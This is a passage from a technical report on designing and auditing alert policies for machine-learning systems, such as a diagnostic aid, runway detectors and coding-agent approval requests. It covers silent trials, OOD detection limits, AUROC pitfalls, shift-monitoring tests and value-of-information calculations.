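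Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people review closely. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and experienced users may both know of more incidents and approve more actions.

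*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work and should not count as evidence of trust. Likewise, if the diagnostic aid learned from overrides without checking whether they were justified, it could stop sending alerts that a tired doctor had dismissed by mistake.

A more promising approach is to ask less often, at better moments. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating when a user should check an agent's progress on a multi-step task. Frequent checks take time, but waiting until the end means the user has to search more steps to find a mistake and the agent has to redo more work. The method estimates the total time for each possible next check, working backwards from the end of the task, and chooses the schedule with the lowest expected time.

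The researchers tested the calculated schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing three kinds of task. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. Because the comparison was with a single check, the experiment doesn't show how much users would gain from getting fewer requests instead of constant ones. The model also assumes that users notice any mistake when they check. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed a mistake in 5 of 40 trials, and the Anthropic figures suggest that people may miss far more when requests are frequent.

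### What an alert should say

A doctor who sees only the warning "The model may not apply to this patient" can't easily tell whether it is right, and if she believes it, she still doesn't know what to do. A more useful message would be: "This aid considers only A, B and C, and all three findings together are rare in each of them. Before treating for A, repeat the test for finding 2 and ask about recent travel."

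The longer message could change every quantity in the rule. The doctor can check it, so she may heed more of the correct alerts and fewer of the false ones. The message also gives her a better chance of finding the right treatment. If that chance rises from one half to three quarters, $L$ rises from 100 to 150. If she also heeds 70% of correct alerts and 20% of false ones, and reading the longer message raises $c$ to 1.5, the alert for the patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139 is worth 12.8 instead of 5.1.

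Those figures are invented, and the evidence for such messages is mostly indirect. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal patients that appeared after nurses had completed the suicide assessment and gave them no action to take. Another alert prompted physicians to verify a medication list before pharmacists had done their part. Rewording these alerts would not have been enough, because the people who received them could not usefully act on them at the time.

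Approval requests often have a similar fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with how coding agents handle files. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions without prompting, and in 31 the request did not make the effects of the command clear. A request to run a short setup script can look routine even if the script could do almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could undo the action. An alert from the diagnostic aid could similarly state how long the doctor can safely wait before starting treatment.

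People pay more attention to some requests than others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan is easier to understand than a command, which may explain part of the difference. But users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach.

Caglar and Sreedharan warn that unnecessary information could overwhelm people and lead them to ignore later messages. Their assistant therefore gives only the smallest set of facts that would stop the user from following a plan that fails. In the kitchen, it would tell her about the oil and leave out everything else she doesn't know. They tested their method on standard planning problems, so its effect on real users is still uncertain.

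Pointing to the doubtful part of an answer can also mislead people. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a language model. When the system marked its uncertainty about individual words or word fragments, participants agreed with it more often but were no better at detecting its errors. When it marked uncertainty about the relations stated in its answer, they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the marks to show them where the problems were.

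This is a particular risk for the diagnostic aid, because disease D can make a correct test result look suspect. A doctor who repeats the test and gets the same result might feel safe treating the patient for A. The message should therefore tell her what to do if the result is confirmed, such as consulting a specialist before starting the drug.

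## Checking whether an alert policy pays for itself

Most of the numbers in the alert rule are estimates, so even a carefully chosen threshold can produce a policy that does more harm than good. To find out, a hospital can audit the policy by counting its correct and false alerts and adding up their benefits and harms.

### A silent trial

The audit starts with a silent trial, in which the aid records every alert it would have sent but shows none. The doctor treats her patients as usual. Later, reviewers establish what each patient really had. They should not know which patients the aid flagged, because knowing might lead them to look harder for problems in those patients.

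Suppose the trial includes 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are uncovered. With the running values ($L = 100$, $D = 2$, $h = 0.5$, $c = 1$), a correct alert gains 49 on average and a false one loses 2. The table compares two policies that each detect 60 of the 100 failures.

| Correct alerts | False alerts | Gain from correct alerts | Loss from false alerts | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 2,940 | 600 | +2,340 |
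| 60 | 2,000 | 2,940 | 4,000 | −1,060 |

A hospital that looked only at the detection rate couldn't tell these policies apart. A policy with 60 correct alerts breaks even at 1,470 false ones. The policy with 2,000 false alerts would lose 60 even if the doctor heeded every alert.

The silent trial also shows what the doctor does without alerts. Suppose she noticed 15 of the 60 failures herself and changed the treatment. Alerts could then help only the other 45 patients, and the net result of the better policy would fall from 2,340 to 1,590.

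It is harder to find out how doctors would respond to alerts. The hospital can show a doctor some of her old records with the alerts added and ask what she would have changed. Her answers will probably overstate $h$, because she isn't busy with another patient or tired of alerts. If $h$ is really 0.1, the better policy gains only 180.

If the silent trial looks promising, the hospital should therefore turn the alerts on for a random half of its doctors and compare the two groups' decisions and their patients' outcomes. It should randomize by doctor, not by patient, so that the comparison includes any loss from doctors relying on the absence of an alert.

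A silent trial also means withholding warnings that might help someone. One safeguard is to have a specialist check the strongest alerts in time to intervene, and to count those patients separately.

### Failures that nobody flagged

Reviewing only the 360 patients flagged under the better policy would take less work, but the hospital would find 60 failures and miss the other 40. It might then wrongly conclude that the model fails for 0.6% of patients and that the policy detects every failure.

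The net result of 2,340 would still be right, because a patient without an alert adds nothing to the sum. But the hospital would misjudge alternative policies. Suppose another policy flags 590 patients, of whom 90 are uncovered, including the 60 the hospital already knows about. If the hospital counts every other patient as covered, this policy seems to have 60 correct alerts and 530 false ones, for a net result of 1,880. The true result is 3,410, so the hospital would reject a policy that is better than its own.

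To avoid this, the reviewers should examine a random sample of unflagged patients as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If they examine 500 of the 9,640 unflagged patients, each failure they find represents about 19 in the whole unflagged group. With 40 hidden failures in that group, they should expect to find two, but they have a 12% chance of finding none. With a sample of 2,000, they should expect to find about eight, and their estimate of the total would typically be off by about 12.

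Reviewers can find more failures per record by concentrating on patients just below the cutoff. They still need to review some patients with low scores, because the surprise index can't detect failures among those patients at any reasonable cutoff.

### Do unfamiliar inputs cause errors?

The same audit works for classifiers that learn from examples, such as those that recognize objects in images. Their usual alarm is *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which flags inputs unlike the training data. But a classifier can still handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and it can also make errors on familiar ones.

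*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on a program that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The program made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amounts of edge detail. A second monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the program's design limits. A third flagged images where the program's internal signals differed from those that accompanied correct detections in training.

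The middle columns of the table are percentages of all images. The last column is calculated from them and gives the proportion of flagged images that the program got wrong.

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Errors among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Design limits | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| OOD and internal signals | 7.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
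| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Flagging images at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the OOD monitor was hardly better than chance at finding errors. Adding it to the monitor of internal signals catches errors on another 3.1% of images but needlessly rejects another 13.6%. That is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching an error is more than 4.4 times the harm of a needless rejection. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still reject too many images for safety-critical use.

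The OOD monitor caught many more errors when the researchers corrupted the images, but it also flagged nearly every image that the program got right. With a medium amount of random noise, the program was wrong about 60% of the images. The OOD monitor flagged every image, while the monitor of internal signals flagged only about one in 16 of the errors. With light noise, the OOD monitor flagged 99.8% of images, although the program was right about 68% of them. These alerts seem useful for telling maintainers that a camera is faulty, but they don't help a pilot decide which detections to trust.

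Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that image classifiers, like the diagnostic aid, can fail when the right answer is not among their options. A program trained only to distinguish cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence.

In tests of 14 image classifiers, several confidence-based scores passed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when each threshold was set to pass 95% of familiar ones. With the running costs, an alarm for the diagnostic aid that detected 40% of failures at a 5% false-alert rate would gain about 970 over 10,000 patients. It would lose about 800 if only one patient in 1,000 were not covered by the model.

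An alarm based on confidence scores may also flag a familiar image as unfamiliar when several labels fit it. The scores separated such images from truly unfamiliar ones only slightly better than chance.

Measuring how probable an input is under a model of the training data does not solve the problem either. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that detection requires a likelihood ratio, like the one in the odds formula for $\varepsilon^*$. In their example, familiar data is centred on 0 and unfamiliar data on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Given a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar point, the unfamiliar point has the lower density 86% of the time, but it has the higher value 92% of the time.

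One remedy is to train the classifier on unfamiliar examples so that it gives low-confidence predictions for them. This helped with most of the new kinds of object the researchers tried, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. An audit that counted only alerts would miss that loss. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar training examples resembled those in the test.

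*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection were generally worse at predicting a model's errors. This evidence supports testing an alarm directly on errors, or better, on the losses they cause.

### Why a good accuracy score is not enough

Researchers usually judge OOD detectors by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

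Suppose the hospital can choose between two detectors for its 10,000 patients. Detector X gives all 100 uncovered patients scores in the same range as the top quarter of covered patients, but can't separate the two groups within that range. Detector Y gives 40 uncovered patients scores in the same range as the top 1% of covered patients, but can't distinguish the other 60 from the remaining 99% of covered patients.

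| Detector | AUROC | Correct alerts | False alerts | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.875 | 100 | 2,475 | −50 |
| Y | 0.695 | 40 | 99 | +1,762 |

X has a much better AUROC but does worse at every cutoff because it gives about 25 false alerts for each correct one. The AUROC averages performance over all false-alert rates, including ones no hospital would accept, and does not depend on how rare failures are.

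An AUROC can also reflect a mistake in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose evaluating a classifier's misclassifications and its handling of unfamiliar inputs together. Their system accepts an answer only if an out-of-distribution (OOD) score indicates that the input is familiar and a confidence score indicates that the answer is probably right. They then calculate the error rate among accepted answers, counting every accepted unfamiliar input as an error, and average that rate over different acceptance rates.

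In their example, CutMix, a training method that combines parts of different images, made a classifier better at separating handwritten digits from its usual photographs. Judged on OOD detection alone, CutMix looked like the better choice. But it also made the classifier's confidence a worse guide to its mistakes. On a wider set of clearly unfamiliar images, using the same pair of scores, the average error rate was 39.1% with CutMix and 35.1% with ordinary training.

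The second score helped much more with clearly unfamiliar images than with ones that resembled the training data. For clearly unfamiliar images, the best OOD score lowered the average error rate from 36.8% to 31.3%. For similar images, the best reduction was from 20.2% to 19.6%. This is a problem for the diagnostic aid, since a patient with D may look very much like a patient with A.

These results are also somewhat optimistic. The measure uses the pair of thresholds that worked best in hindsight, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. And in one test, a single set of unfamiliar images contains 49,000, about as many as the familiar set, whereas the aid's model fails for one patient in 100.

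### Separate costs for separate failures

A wrong diagnosis within the model and a disease outside it can lead to very different losses. Suppose that detecting an ordinary error prevents a loss of 20, while detecting an uncovered patient prevents a loss of 100. Monitor P detects 30 ordinary errors and 10 uncovered patients. Monitor Q detects 10 ordinary errors and 25 uncovered patients, with the same number of false alerts. P detects more failures, 40 compared with 35, but Q prevents a total loss of 2,700 and P only 1,600.

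The rule from Franc and colleagues given earlier allows for this difference. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) cites Xia and Bouganis (2022) and Narasimhan and colleagues for methods that combine rejection with OOD detection. Its own method instead represents every kind of shift with one pair of distributions, one for inputs the classifier gets right and one for inputs it gets wrong, so it doesn't need to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ordinary errors.

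Li, Sha and colleagues use two scores but weight both kinds of failure equally. Their comparison includes Plug-in BB, which combines both aims in a single score. On clearly unfamiliar images, the better of its two versions had an average error rate of 35.7%, compared with 36.8% for plain confidence. The improvement is small, but a test with equal weights can't show how much a method would gain from using the right ones.

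In its own audit, a hospital can value ordinary errors separately from failures on cases the model doesn't cover, without a new detector. It needs to record the type of each failure, then choose the pair of cutoffs with the highest net result.

### Tests that respond only to harmful shifts

A change in the inputs may do no harm, so an alarm that responds to every change can lead maintainers to repair a model that still works. In 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a test that raises an alarm only when the model's average loss has risen by more than a set tolerance.

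Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend this test to settings where few correct answers are available. Let $R_0$ be the average loss in normal use, and let $\bar{R}_t$ be the average loss over the first $t$ periods after deployment. The test calculates an upper bound $U_0$ on $R_0$ and a lower bound $L_t$ on $\bar{R}_t$, and gives an alarm when

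$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance. ($L_t$ is unrelated to the avoidable loss $L$.) The lower bound is valid at all times together, so checking it repeatedly doesn't inflate the risk of a false alarm. In most of their experiments, the researchers allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%.

To estimate the loss, the researchers use a second model to provide provisional answers for cases without a confirmed one. They use the few confirmed cases to measure how far these answers distort the estimated loss, then subtract the distortion. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the second model is poor, although a better model makes it more precise.

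The researchers tested the method with one confirmed and 15 unconfirmed cases per period.

| Task | Loss passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of case | Alarm with confirmed cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| A language model answering harder questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

In the image test, a monitor without any confirmed cases raised no alarm during the period studied. The combined method shortened the delay by 20% on images and 12% on questions. That is useful, but the wait is still long.

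Part of the delay comes from averaging over the model's whole history. Suppose the model is normally wrong about 5% of patients and the hospital tolerates a rise of two percentage points. If the error rate jumps to 15% after 1,000 patients, the average passes 7% after another 250. If the jump comes after 10,000 patients, it takes another 2,500. A hospital worried about sudden failures could restart the average regularly, dividing its allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

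Confirmed answers can be hard to get. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that the original test needs these answers either immediately or after a delay. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two alternatives. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Prinster and colleagues (2025) use a test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs, responds quickly to harmful ones, and helps diagnose what changed. Zhang and colleagues caution that methods that use no confirmed answers rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

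After an alarm, the maintainers need to know whether to repair the model or the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) take older cases with known answers and reproduce the observed changes in them. They separate changes in the population from faults in data processing, then estimate how well the model performs now and how much better it would perform if the data were repaired. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. The hospital could use this method to decide whether to fix a laboratory's data feed before rebuilding the aid.

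### Whether further validation is worth buying

A larger audit isn't always worth the work. Suppose that, after a small audit, a hospital thinks its policy has a 70% chance of gaining 2,340 per 10,000 patients and a 30% chance of losing 1,060. The average is a gain of 1,320, so it should keep the policy. A perfect audit would show whether the policy loses, and the hospital could then drop it and avoid the loss, which raises the average to 1,638. The larger audit is therefore worth at most 318 per 10,000 patients. If it required reviewing 500 records at a cost of 5 each, the hospital would need about 79,000 future patients to recover the cost.

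Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, apply the same reasoning to models that estimate a patient's risk. Their measure is again net benefit, which for a treatment threshold $z$ is

$$\text{NB} = P(\text{true positive}) - P(\text{false positive})\,\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 2%, this means that one correct treatment is worth as much as avoiding 49 unnecessary ones.

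The researchers resample the development data and refit the model 1,000 times. They treat each refitted model as the true model, and calculate the net benefit of using it, of using the original model, and of treating everyone. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. The expected value of perfect information is the average net benefit of using the true model minus the highest average net benefit among the other three strategies.

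They tried this on 1,000 patients from a large trial of heart attack treatments. At a 2% threshold, treating everyone had a net benefit of 0.0478, using the model 0.0484, and using the correct model 0.0489. Perfect information was therefore worth 0.0005 per patient, or one more correct treatment per 2,000 patients. With all 40,830 patients in the trial, it was worth less than 0.00001.

Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, calculate the value of collecting a further sample of a given size. This value can't exceed the value of perfect information. Both papers concern data for building a model. A hospital deciding whether to pay for more validation of a finished model needs a separate calculation, like the one for external validation described earlier, because it would be learning whether to use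 the model, not how to correct it.

These calculations assume that the model has the right form. Refitting the diagnostic aid on resampled records would change its probabilities for A, B and C, but no refitted version would include D. With enough records, the refitted versions would give nearly the same probabilities and the calculated value of information would fall almost to zero, even though the aid still failed for one patient in 100. A value near zero shows that more data of the same kind won't improve the model much, but the model may still be wrong.

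Sadatsafavi and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and advise caution with machine learning models. They also exclude differences between the patients used to build the model and those it will serve. Adding a known predictor to the refitted models accounts for the loss from leaving that predictor out, but this is possible only if the records contain it. An audit that independently confirms each patient's diagnosis can reveal a disease missing from the model, so a low value of information is no reason to skip the audit.

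### Signs that a policy is failing

With the running costs, an alert policy produces a net loss if fewer than about 4% of its alerts are correct. The table lists this and other warning signs that an audit can reveal, with the most likely fix for each.

| Sign | Repair |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 4% of alerts are correct | Raise the cutoff |
| Flagged patients are hardly more likely to be uncovered than others | Replace the straw model or detector, since moving the cutoff won't help |
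| Many missed failures have scores just below the cutoff | Lower the cutoff, if the extra detections outweigh the extra false alerts |
| Many missed failures have ordinary scores | Choose a straw model based on those failures, or add the missing disease |
| Doctors ignore correct alerts | Change the message or its timing |
| Doctors had usually noticed the problem already | Replace the alert with a note in the record |
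| Alerts are correct but the treatment would be the same | Limit alerts to cases where the treatment would differ |
| Doctors heed fewer alerts each month | Remove the weakest alerts |
| One combination of findings causes most of the correct alerts | Repair that part of the model |
| Alerts increase suddenly after a change of equipment or software | Check the data before changing the model |
| The net gain depends on one or two very costly cases | Review more failures before changing the cutoff |

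After any repair, the hospital should test the new policy on new patients, because a cutoff chosen to work best on one set of patients will usually do worse on the next. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them on another. Those thresholds had a combined accuracy score of 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the best thresholds in hindsight. A hospital that tunes its alerts on last year's failures should expect a similar drop if this year's patients have a different missing disease.
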